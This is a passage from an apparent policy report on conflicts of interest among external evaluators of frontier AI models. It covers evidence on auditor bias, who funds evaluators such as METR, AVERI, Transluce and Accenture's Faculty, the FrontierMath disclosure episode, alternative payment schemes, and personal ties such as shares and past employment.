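The experts scored each offender with two well-researched risk assessment tools. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 80% of the prosecution's experts would have scored the offender higher than the average defence expert did. The effect was smaller in other comparisons, and only some of the experts showed it.

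The researchers later sent the experts their scores so they could see how they compared with the others. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still did not see themselves as biased.

Accountants show a similar tendency. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four firm five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The difference is modest, but the auditors had no real client and no fee at stake. They also had reason to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after auditing the fraudulent energy company Enron.

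A second experiment tested whether people could put this bias aside if they were paid to be accurate. Volunteers, most of them probably students, acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. After advising their clients, they privately gave the experimenters their honest estimate of the company's value, and could earn an extra $3 for coming close to the $14 million estimated by a panel of professors. The sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

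Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some a small sum with the prospect of more from the client. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates, but with only 56 agents, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the agents on a fixed fee were biased even though they had nothing to gain from it. A rule like Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result therefore removes one reason to lie, but an auditor may still be inclined to believe the client's view.

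These agents had acted as advocates before they had to be impartial. Auditors are not supposed to act as advocates, so the result is most relevant to evaluators who advise a developer on its safeguards and then assess them.

In Gujarat, by contrast, changing auditors' incentives clearly helped. One likely reason is that a pollution reading leaves little room for sincere disagreement. Such changes should work best when someone else can repeat the measurement, and less well when the auditor has to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough.

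### Why good intentions and disclosure may not be enough

Murrie says in Medical Xpress' *Bias in the courtroom* (2013) that most forensic experts try to be objective and take pride in it. Their effort doesn't help much if they can't tell when they are failing to be objective.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that the pressures on professionals build up too gradually for most of them to notice, a process they call "moral seduction". For example, an AI evaluator might accept one vague safety claim in a developer's report because the rest of the report is good. A year later the same wording looks normal, and objecting would mean admitting that the evaluator should have objected the first time. The threat of a penalty wouldn't change much, because the evaluator never decides to mislead anyone and doesn't think it is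 doing anything wrong.

Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves readers to correct for the bias themselves. If an evaluator concludes that a model would be little help to someone planning a biological attack, and discloses that the developer paid for the work, readers have reason to doubt the conclusion but cannot tell how much to doubt it, and it may be entirely correct.

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that disclosure might even increase the bias of the auditors who make it, according to a summary on Management And Accounting Web. One possible reason is that people who have warned their readers feel less obliged to be impartial.

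The United States tried disclosure shortly before the Enron scandal. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed banning auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients. Accounting firms lobbied hard against the ban, and the Commission settled for a rule that mainly required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues point out that the rule did not prevent the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, though it had little time to work.

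Disclosure is still useful because researchers can check whether evaluators paid by developers report fewer problems, if enough evaluators say who paid them. That comparison would help readers more than a warning in any single report.

### Credit ratings and shopping for a lenient assessor

Murrie's experiment was designed to rule out the effect of clients choosing experts who already agree with them. In the credit rating market, that kind of choice was a large part of the problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to judge how safe their securities were, including bundles of risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the real risk.

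Shopping of this kind can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. If three agencies each have a 30% chance of mistakenly giving a weak security the top rating, and their mistakes are independent, a bank that tries all three has a 66% chance of getting at least one top rating (1 − 0.7³). Investors may never hear about the other ratings.

Business interests also seem to have affected the agencies' judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team rated one type of security more accurately than its business-oriented team. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency probably had more business at stake.

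An AI developer could likewise have several evaluators test a model and quote only the most favourable evaluation. Requiring developers to name every evaluator they used would make this easier to notice.

### Can reputation keep assessors honest?

Defenders of the auditee-pays model argue that an assessor's reputation is its main asset, because companies pay for an outside opinion that other people trust. On this view, an assessor that approves everything will eventually lose that trust and, with it, its clients. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman acknowledge that some researchers expect the threat of lawsuits and other outside accountability to be enough to keep auditors honest.

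Reputation can change the result of the earlier calculation. If exposure would cost the auditor 3 million in business from other clients, on top of the 500,000 penalty, a 10% chance of discovery makes a false assurance cost 350,000 on average, more than the 300,000 cost of reporting the problem. By this reasoning, a large firm with many clients should be more trustworthy than a small one. The negative opinions that big accounting firms gave European platforms are consistent with this, and even in Gujarat there was some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

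An auditor can have one reputation with investors and the public, who want it to be accurate, and another with the companies that hire it, which may prefer it to be lenient. In Gujarat, where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors evidently found it worthwhile to underreport pollution.

An auditor's reputation also suffers only after a failure becomes public. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms and had much to lose, yet it audited Enron, WorldCom and Waste Management, all of which overstated their profits. It lost its reputation and then its business, but too late to protect the investors who had relied on its audits. A firm's size may also be less of a safeguard than it seems, because a client that matters little to the whole firm may matter a lot to the partner who handles it and signs the report.

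### How far the evidence applies to AI

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI evaluators who take no money from developers still depend on them for access to future models, which may tempt them to soften their conclusions. These evaluators would weigh future access as paid auditors weigh future fees. Random assignment would reverse a decision to soften findings only if it came with guaranteed access, since a developer could otherwise accept its assigned evaluator and show it very little.

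The Gujarat results apply best to narrow tests that someone can repeat. If an evaluator reports that a model failed at a set of hacking tasks, a second team could rerun some of them, though it would need the same model version and tools because results can depend heavily on both. A judgment that a model's overall risk is acceptable is much harder to re-check, because AI risk has no equivalent of a legal pollution limit. Paying evaluators for accuracy would also be hard when nobody knows the right answer. A bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator might encourage both to give the conventional answer.

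Random assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. A random draw of virology specialists might have two or three candidates. There are also few developers, so losing one as a client would hurt an AI evaluator far more than losing one factory would hurt an auditor in Gujarat.

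Vannutelli found that the reform in Italy had larger effects when the auditors had more expertise. This supports drawing only from evaluators qualified to assess the risk in question, even if the pool is small. Evaluators might also need to stay for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and a developer's systems probably take at least as long to understand.

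The drop in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI, because it depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. A more honest evaluation might not change what a developer does if a bad result brings no penalty or delay.

The experiments on unconscious bias are probably more relevant to AI. According to the summary of Bazerman and his co-authors' article, even a little ambiguity is enough to bias judgements, and AI evaluation involves a lot of it. The forensic experts had well-researched scoring tools and still disagreed depending on who they thought had hired them. An evaluator deciding whether a developer's safety argument is convincing has less guidance than they did.

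The size of the bias could be quite different for AI evaluators, however. Courtroom experts know they are on one of two opposing sides, while AI evaluators may not think of the developer as their side. Some evaluators entered the field because they were worried about AI, which could make them harsher. Researchers could adapt Murrie's experiment by giving evaluators the same risk report and telling half that the developer had hired them and half that a regulator had. Finding 100 participants would be difficult, since that would be a large share of the field.

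Concern for their reputation should make evaluators more careful about some claims about AI than about others. Once a model is on sale, many people try to get around its safeguards, so an evaluator who called them robust could be proved wrong within days. A mistaken claim that a model could not contribute to a catastrophe might go unnoticed for years, because catastrophes are rare even when the risk is too high.

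Brundage and colleagues think evaluators paid by insurers or regulators would have better incentives than those paid by developers, but they consider the evidence too limited to recommend any particular payment model for frontier AI.

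## Who pays AI evaluators, and the alternatives

Nobody has run an experiment comparing ways of paying AI evaluators, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors, so each evaluator has written its own funding policy. The best-known nonprofits refuse fees from developers but accept other help, some of which would be harder to replace than a fee.

### What evaluators take from developers

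METR is funded by donations. In 2024 these included about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from wealthy donors. According to The Straits Times, METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But it has used developers' models for free, along with computing credits that cover the cost of running a model during tests.

AVERI similarly refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts API credits, which let it use a developer's models without paying the usual charge. The ban doesn't cover donations from a developer's other employees, who may also own shares in the company. When someone on X asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for an audit, AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

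Some companies cover SecureBio's costs, and commercial evaluators charge for their work. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, is a company, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This looked a lot like contract work to thezvi, who also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

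| Evaluator | Money from developers | Other help from developers | Main source of other funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Free model access, computing credits | Donations |
| AVERI | No cash | API credits | Donations |
| Transluce, in its OpenAI pilot | None | Computing power, devices, workspace | Donations |
| SecureBio | Some companies cover its costs | Model access | Donations and grants |
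| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic pays for the work | Access comparable to an employee's | Accenture's other business |

An evaluator can become financially dependent on a developer that covers only its costs and pays no fee, because those costs include salaries. If the developer's payments support three people in a team of ten, the evaluator has to find other money or lay them off when the payments stop.

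### Help that isn't cash

Credits can be valued at the developer's normal prices, so a developer that supplies credits for $200,000 worth of tests (an invented figure) has in effect given the evaluator $200,000. A donor could pay for the same tests instead, but couldn't provide access to a model that isn't on sale yet. An evaluator that takes no money but specialises in unreleased models can therefore be more dependent on a developer than an evaluator that charges a fee to test released products.

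The nonprofit Transluce takes no payment for its six-week embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two also intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing up its pilot findings while it negotiates for the access it wants next.

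Transluce has partly protected itself by promising to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI would get some bad publicity if it cut off an evaluator after an unfavorable report. Agreeing on the 2027 terms before the pilot began would have been safer.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) identifies future access as one of the gaps in AEF-1. His example is an evaluator who worries that he'll never be invited back unless he writes a glowing report. A disclosure rule handles this badly because the developer need not make any threat or promise that could be disclosed, and the evaluator may not know how much the worry affected the report.

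Legislators can weaken this dependence by requiring developers to give evaluators access, so that evaluators owe them nothing for it. The EU Code of Practice already requires developers to give external evaluators free access for testing models that could pose systemic risks (Fortune, 2026). However, the Code has exemptions and lets developers choose their evaluators, so developers still have many opportunities to grant favours.

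A developer can also influence who does the work even when the evaluator refuses payment. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of its evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI can screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a developer could use them to keep out someone it finds difficult.

### Anthropic and Accenture

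Under Anthropic's September 2026 agreement with Accenture, the embedded evaluators come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. They will evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models, test the models' safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, looking for signs that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic describes this as money for building capacity in the field, which is different from a fee. The deal isn't exclusive. Accenture may evaluate other developers, and Anthropic planned to add more evaluators within weeks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

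The two companies were already close. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic (2025) announced that it would become one of Accenture's "select strategic partners" and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture also agreed to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, available to tens of thousands of its developers, which made it the tool's largest deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The companies have also launched a cybersecurity product, Cyber.AI, which Accenture promotes on its website.

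Accenture therefore buys from Anthropic, sells alongside it and evaluates it. If Faculty reported that Claude's safeguards were weak, Accenture's consultants would find it harder to sell Claude to a bank. Faculty's staff would understand this without anyone at Accenture telling them to be lenient.

Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year and could survive losing Anthropic's business. It is less clear whether Faculty could. Accenture's own $1 billion also gives it a stake in the success of embedded evaluation as a product, because it can earn the money back only if developers keep hiring it, and there are very few frontier developers. It therefore has a reason to please developers in general, but it will also need a reputation for honesty if governments or insurers are to take its reports seriously.

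Accenture announced a similar sales partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This makes Accenture less likely to favour Anthropic over its main competitor. But Accenture still has a reason to play down findings that would embarrass both companies, and it would have the same conflict of interest if it evaluated OpenAI.

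### The evaluators' letter, and Anthropic's reasons

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that researchers published on the day of the Accenture announcement, doesn't mention Accenture. It also sets no threshold for the "significant commercial business" that evaluators should avoid, though a joint business group and 30,000 trained staff would surely exceed any reasonable threshold.

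The letter allows a developer to pay its evaluator, but calls for funding arrangements that leave evaluators confident they "will remain funded" even after unflattering reports. This condition is harder to meet than the ban on contingent fees, since a developer that pays a fixed fee can still decline to renew the contract. A five-year contract that the developer can't end because of a bad finding would come closer to meeting the condition.

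The signatories have interests of their own. They include the heads of Transluce and AVERI and staff from METR and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. A rule against other commercial business would exclude Accenture and most large consulting firms from work that these organisations also do. But Illinois legislators, who don't compete for this work, had already adopted a similar rule for the state's required audits.

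Anthropic defends paying evaluators directly as a temporary measure, citing the "importance and urgency" of the work and the lack of any settled system for funding evaluators. It says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, a proposal it had already made in its Advanced AI Framework in June. In the meantime, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. METR, for example, would use its own money.

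Urgency is a good reason for Anthropic to pay somebody now, but a weaker reason to pay a business partner. Anthropic's best argument for choosing Accenture is probably that it can hire and train people quickly, while specialised evaluators have few staff. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge comes from the same consulting work that creates the conflict of interest, so a firm without the conflict would probably know less.

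Having both paid and unpaid evaluators could be useful. If METR, which is unpaid, and Faculty, which is paid, examine the same model or safeguard, outsiders will be able to compare their findings. The comparison would be rough, because the two differ in much more than who pays them, but nobody has even that much evidence now.

### FrontierMath: what late disclosure costs

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Professional mathematicians had written hundreds of new problems for it, and the best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had supported the benchmark until around that time, in an updated version of its paper.

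In January 2025 it became clear that many of the mathematicians hadn't known that OpenAI had funded the dataset and could see much of it. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing either fact until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

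Later that month Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the solutions to all except a planned "holdout" set of 50, which Epoch would keep back so that it could check OpenAI's results. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the holdout set, people would have reason to suspect that OpenAI had trained it on those problems.

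A set of 50 problems is enough to detect a big difference but not a small one. If a model can solve 25% of such problems, its score on 50 of them has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50), or about 6 percentage points. Scores between roughly 13% and 37% would be unsurprising, so a score of 18% would prove little, though a score of 4% would be alarming.

No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Its result still lost credibility, because people learned only after hearing the score that the company had paid for the test and held most of the answers. Some mathematicians might have refused to take part if they had known, but they were not told in time to decide.

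Epoch promised to tell future contributors upfront who was funding a project and who would see their work. When it launched a harder set of FrontierMath problems in July 2025, it disclosed OpenAI's role from the start. Its independence in fact may have been greater than its critics feared. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 and published a score of around 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. The gap may have come from differences in the model, the computing power and the selection of problems, but Epoch still published a result that risked upsetting its funder.

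FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, so little harm came of the episode. The same contract terms would be much more serious for a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator can protect itself fairly easily by refusing any contract that forbids it to name its funder.

### Five ways to pay evaluators differently

Kalkar and colleagues frame the problem as "separating who pays from who evaluates". They treat collecting the money and distributing it as separate tasks, which is useful because a scheme can do one well and the other badly. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to auditee-pays models explored urgently, and their paper has an appendix on the risks of those models and the alternatives to them. The main alternatives differ in who sets the evaluator's fee and who assigns its work.

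| Arrangement | Who sets the fee? | Who assigns the evaluator? | What can go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays but doesn't select | A regulator, ideally through a fixed scale | A regulator, or a draw among qualified evaluators | The company withholds access, or a low fee leads to shallow work |
| An industry fund | The fund's board | The board or a panel it appoints | Companies control the board or stop contributing |
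| A compulsory levy | A separate administrator | The administrator | Industry lobbies the administrator, or legislators abolish the levy |
| A public evaluator | Government, through its budget | Government staff do the work | Ministers change the priorities, or companies refuse access |
| Philanthropy | Donor and evaluator agree on a grant | The evaluator picks its projects, if the developer lets it in | Donors' investments or opinions influence the work |

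### When the company pays but doesn't choose

A regulator could pick the evaluator, perhaps by lot as in Gujarat and Italy, while the developer still pays for each assessment. This would be the smallest change from current practice.

If a developer is assigned an evaluator and can't go elsewhere, the evaluator could charge whatever it liked. If the developer sets the fee instead, it can offer too little for careful work. A regulator could publish a fixed price for each type of assessment, but then an evaluator could increase its profit by doing less work. Paying by the day would reward slow work. A sensible compromise might be a daily rate, a limit on the number of days, and a second evaluator who occasionally repeats some of the tests.

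Developers could adopt a weaker version without a regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose standardised terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors. At present a developer can give one evaluator four months and another six weeks, as OpenAI has done with Apollo Research and Transluce. Such differences may suit the tasks, but they also let a developer reward evaluators it likes with better terms. Standard contracts would make that harder, though the developer could still choose which evaluators got one.

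### Pooled money, voluntary or compulsory

In a pooled fund, several companies pay into one account and somebody else spends the money on evaluators. An old precedent comes from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person. The association became the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now certify German cars and much else. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite this precedent in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* to support an AI Assessment Fund, which companies would initially finance through the Frontier Model Forum.

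The boiler owners had a strong reason to pay for honest inspections because the boilers were on their own premises. An AI developer bears only part of the harm if someone uses its model in a cyberattack on a hospital, so it has less reason to want a strict inspector. The Frontier Model Forum already helps run an AI Safety Fund, which started in 2023 with more than $10 million from its members and several charities. The money is useful for research but far too little to evaluate every frontier model.

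Suppose five developers pay $200 million a year into a voluntary fund, in proportion to their revenue. If one of them earns half of their combined revenue, it pays $100 million. When an evaluator publishes a damaging report about that company, the company can threaten to leave, which would halve the fund's budget. Every evaluator therefore has reason to worry about what the others publish, even though none of them would lose a client. A careless developer can also save money by refusing to join.

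A compulsory levy solves both problems because a company can't leave. If the five developers together earned $100 billion, a 0.2% levy would raise the same $200 million, which happens to be the yearly average of Anthropic's planned investment. A levy would also benefit Anthropic commercially, since competitors would have to share a cost it now bears voluntarily. That benefit isn't an argument against a levy, and competitors who resist one have commercial reasons too.

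American financial auditing has such a levy. Since 2002 listed companies have had to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. Each company pays roughly in proportion to its market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget, so a company that dislikes the board can't punish it by paying less, but it can lobby Congress. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold the board into the Commission, but the Senate dropped the plan.

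Under a levy, the administrator has the most power in the system, because it decides which evaluators qualify, which risks get money and how much a good assessment should cost. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight of AI, and a single fund could concentrate control in this way. Its administrator could spend nearly all the money on the risk of AI escaping human control, or none of it, depending on how seriously it took that risk. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need independent verification, partly to guard against such ideological capture. Legislators could likewise decide how to divide the money broadly among risks and let the administrator choose the projects.

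A small fund could also have problems with evaluators who have worked for nobody else. An evaluator that gets 90% of its income from one administrator has only replaced one dominant client with another. The new client has no product to sell, which is a big improvement, but it may dislike reports that make its earlier choices look bad.

### Government evaluators

Governments can employ evaluators directly. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million of public money. The institute doesn't need developers' fees, and it can afford to hire people with experience at the leading companies. But taxpayers bear the cost. Kalkar and colleagues ask how evaluators can be financially independent without burdening the public. One answer would be a levy to fund a government evaluator.

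Publicly funded evaluators depend on politicians. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute and narrowed its focus to serious security risks, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. A few months later the American government renamed its own institute CAISI and changed its mission. These may have been reasonable choices about priorities, but politicians made them. An evaluator that hopes to keep its budget will notice which findings the government wants.

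Governments also have business with developers. Britain signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services the day it renamed the institute, and signed one with OpenAI that July. It also wants AI companies to invest in the country. This conflict of interest is similar to Accenture's, although a parliament and the press can question a minister more easily than anyone can question a consulting firm.

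The more immediate weakness is that the institute's access depends on developers' goodwill, much as METR's does, because its agreements with them are voluntary. A government, unlike a charity, can require access by law, as the EU has done.

### Donors and their interests

Philanthropy has funded most existing independent evaluation, and it let METR test models years before any law required such tests. Donors can fund evaluators for several years without asking for a product or a favourable report. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and small for the job. METR's $17 million from the Audacious Project is less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in an average year.

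The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman traced the funding of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support organisations presenting themselves as independent evaluators. One such investor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is also a major donor to AI safety work. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

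Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that funded the oil industry's environmental inspectors. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks its staff whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies this test to METR's funders and thinks many people would, whatever the donors' intentions.

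The criticism is stronger about independence in appearance than about independence in fact. An investor in Anthropic would profit if evaluators were lenient with Anthropic or harsh on its competitors, but a donor who gives through a charity usually has no say in a particular report. Many of these donors also say they fund evaluation because they fear what AI could do, so evaluators may instead feel some pressure to find danger. Critics who say METR is too soft on Anthropic and critics who call it alarmist could both be partly right, on different questions.

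Selling the shares or moving them into a charitable vehicle, as some donors have done, removes the personal profit but not always the interest, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares can make more grants when their price rises. Bak-Coleman argues in his second post that evaluators can follow AEF-1 while their donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 could close this gap by asking evaluators to list large donors and those donors' known investments in the developer under assessment or its competitors. Small donors would hardly matter, since an evaluator that got 60% of its income from one investor in the developer would have much more to explain than one that got 2% from each of thirty people.

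## Personal ties: past jobs, shares and shared views

Even if an organisation refuses all money from a developer, its evaluators can own shares in the developer, have worked there or be married to an employee. Such ties are common because many evaluators learned their skills at the companies they now assess. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, led OpenAI's policy research team and its team on readiness for very advanced AI, according to MINT Research. METR's chief executive has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bak-Coleman also cites Guidelight, whose chief executive was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

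Remedies for personal ties include disclosing them, staying out of the work (recusal), selling shares, observing a cooling-off period and choosing a team with mixed backgrounds. The right choice depends mainly on how strong the incentive is and whether the tie can be ended.

### Shares and options

Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million of a developer's shares from an earlier job, and her report would lower the share price by 5%. Publishing it would cost her $100,000. Options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, can create an even stronger incentive not to publish. If she can buy at $80 and the shares trade at $100, she would make $20 on each. A 5% fall would cut her gain by a quarter, to $15.

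An expert who discloses her shares in a company still loses money if her findings lower their value, so selling the shares or staying out of the work is a better remedy. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit and should disclose indirect interests, while everyone else on the audit only has to disclose their shares. Many experts in frontier AI own such shares, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors.

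The compromise works only if the lead auditor really makes the decisions. If a specialist with shares is the only person on the team who understands a virology test, the lead has little basis for overruling him. Brundage and colleagues accept that a lead could be a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest having lead auditors sign their findings, a rule that has improved results in financial auditing.

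AEF-1 is stricter about shares. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it.

Former employees may be unable to sell their shares even if they want to, because many frontier developers are still private companies whose shares are hard to sell at short notice. Other people may own a tiny part of a developer through an index fund without having chosen to. If an evaluator has $50,000 in a fund that puts 5% of its money into a technology company, and a tenth of that company's value comes from its stake in the developer, her share of the developer is worth $250. If the developer's value fell by 5%, she would lose $12.50. A ban on holdings like this would exclude almost anyone with a pension and prevent very little bias.

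### Past and future jobs

A former employee may hesitate to criticise safeguards that she helped build or that her old teammates still run. If she left after a quarrel, she may be too harsh. Someone who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to please its managers, though he might also try to impress them by finding flaws that others missed.

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman points out that someone who resigned last week, or has a job offer from the developer, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

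Bak-Coleman gives two real cases. One person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. METR seems to have disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his old job. Neither case shows that a tie changed a finding, but both show that an evaluator can fill in the checklist correctly and still leave out something many readers would want to know.

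The usual remedy is a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues want one before an evaluator assesses a former employer and another before she joins a company she has assessed. The first gives loyalties time to fade and makes it less likely that she will have to judge her own work. The second makes it harder for the company to reward a favorable report with a job, but it is a real sacrifice for a researcher on a nonprofit salary and might put some people off evaluation altogether. If an evaluator is already discussing a job with the company, it would be simpler for her to report the talks and leave the project.

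If a long wait would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest hiring recent employees as subcontractors for a very specific technical task. For instance, a former engineer could explain how the developer records its agents' actions, while others judge whether the developer reviews enough of them. Auditors would have to justify any exception and disclose it prominently.

### Consulting and joint research

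Consulting can also lead to self-review. Bak-Coleman mentions a researcher who advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on AI and mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. His earlier work would matter more if he had been evaluating the model's ability to persuade.

Joint research can create a similar problem even when no money changes hands. Suppose an evaluator and a developer's staff invent a test for deception and publish it together. The evaluator's reputation now depends partly on the test, so she is unlikely to be the first to notice if it misses the most worrying kind of deception. She may also need the developer's help with her next paper.

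Banning joint research between evaluators and developers would be excessive, because such research is one of the main ways outsiders learn how frontier models work. Instead, if an evaluator advised on or helped to study part of a system, someone else could assess that part. Evaluators could also easily publish a list of their recent co-authors at the developer.

### Family and friends

Married couples usually share their finances, so it makes sense to treat a spouse's shares like the evaluator's own. Other relatives are harder to cover with rules. In a hypothetical example from Bak-Coleman, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company and starts an organisation that evaluates it. No specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal this, although the standard's general duty to disclose conflicts might.

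Friendship is even harder to define. In a field this small, a ban on having friends at a developer would exclude nearly everyone with experience. It would be more practical to ask evaluators whether they are close to anyone whose work they will judge and, if so, to give that part of the job to a colleague. Few people want their friendships or past relationships in a public report, so they could declare these privately to someone outside the project.

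### How the EU and accountants check individual experts

The EU AI Act has a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the AI Office. *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* of the panel's rules bars members from working for or contracting with any AI provider during their term if this could affect their independence. "Any provider" includes competitors. Read broadly, it could also include a university that runs its own AI system, but the condition about independence should keep the ban from applying to most academics.

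Members must also declare any interest that "may reasonably be perceived to compromise" their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They must update the declaration when circumstances change, and the AI Office can dismiss members who break the rules. Past jobs, shares and job offers therefore don't automatically disqualify anyone. This approach is flexible, but it depends heavily on how carefully officials read the declarations. The rules don't apply to evaluators whom developers hire under the Code of Practice.

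Accountants face a similar problem when they rely on an outside expert to estimate an oil reserve or measure pollution. The rules they follow are in HKICPA's *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025), in which Hong Kong's accounting institute reproduces provisions from the international ethics code. An accountant must check three things:

1. Competence: whether the expert has the right knowledge and experience.
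2. Capability: whether the expert has the time and resources to use that competence on this job.
3. Objectivity: whether bias, a conflict of interest or someone's undue influence could affect the expert's judgement.

If the expert fails any of these tests, or the accountant can't tell whether the expert passes, the accountant must not use the work. The second test would be a useful addition to AI rules. SecureBio's staff were surely competent to test OpenAI's Astra, but it is doubtful that four days was enough to make them capable of it, as the second test requires.

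In an audit, the expert and everyone on the expert's team must disclose in writing their shares in the company, their conflicts of interest and their other work for it. They must also disclose their immediate family's shares and conflicts. For companies of public interest, they must add loans, gifts, lawsuits, past and present positions, and public statements in support of the company. The disclosures go back only to the start of the period under audit, so a job that ended earlier could go unreported.

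HKICPA also suggests remedies, such as selling enough shares that the rest no longer matter, removing someone from the team, or giving part of the work to another expert. In new fields, where credentials may not exist yet, the accountant can consider an expert's experience in a similar field.

These provisions are written for cases where someone other than the party being assessed checks the expert. A regulator or an independent lead auditor, rather than the developer, should therefore apply the three tests to AI evaluators.

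### One social and intellectual circle

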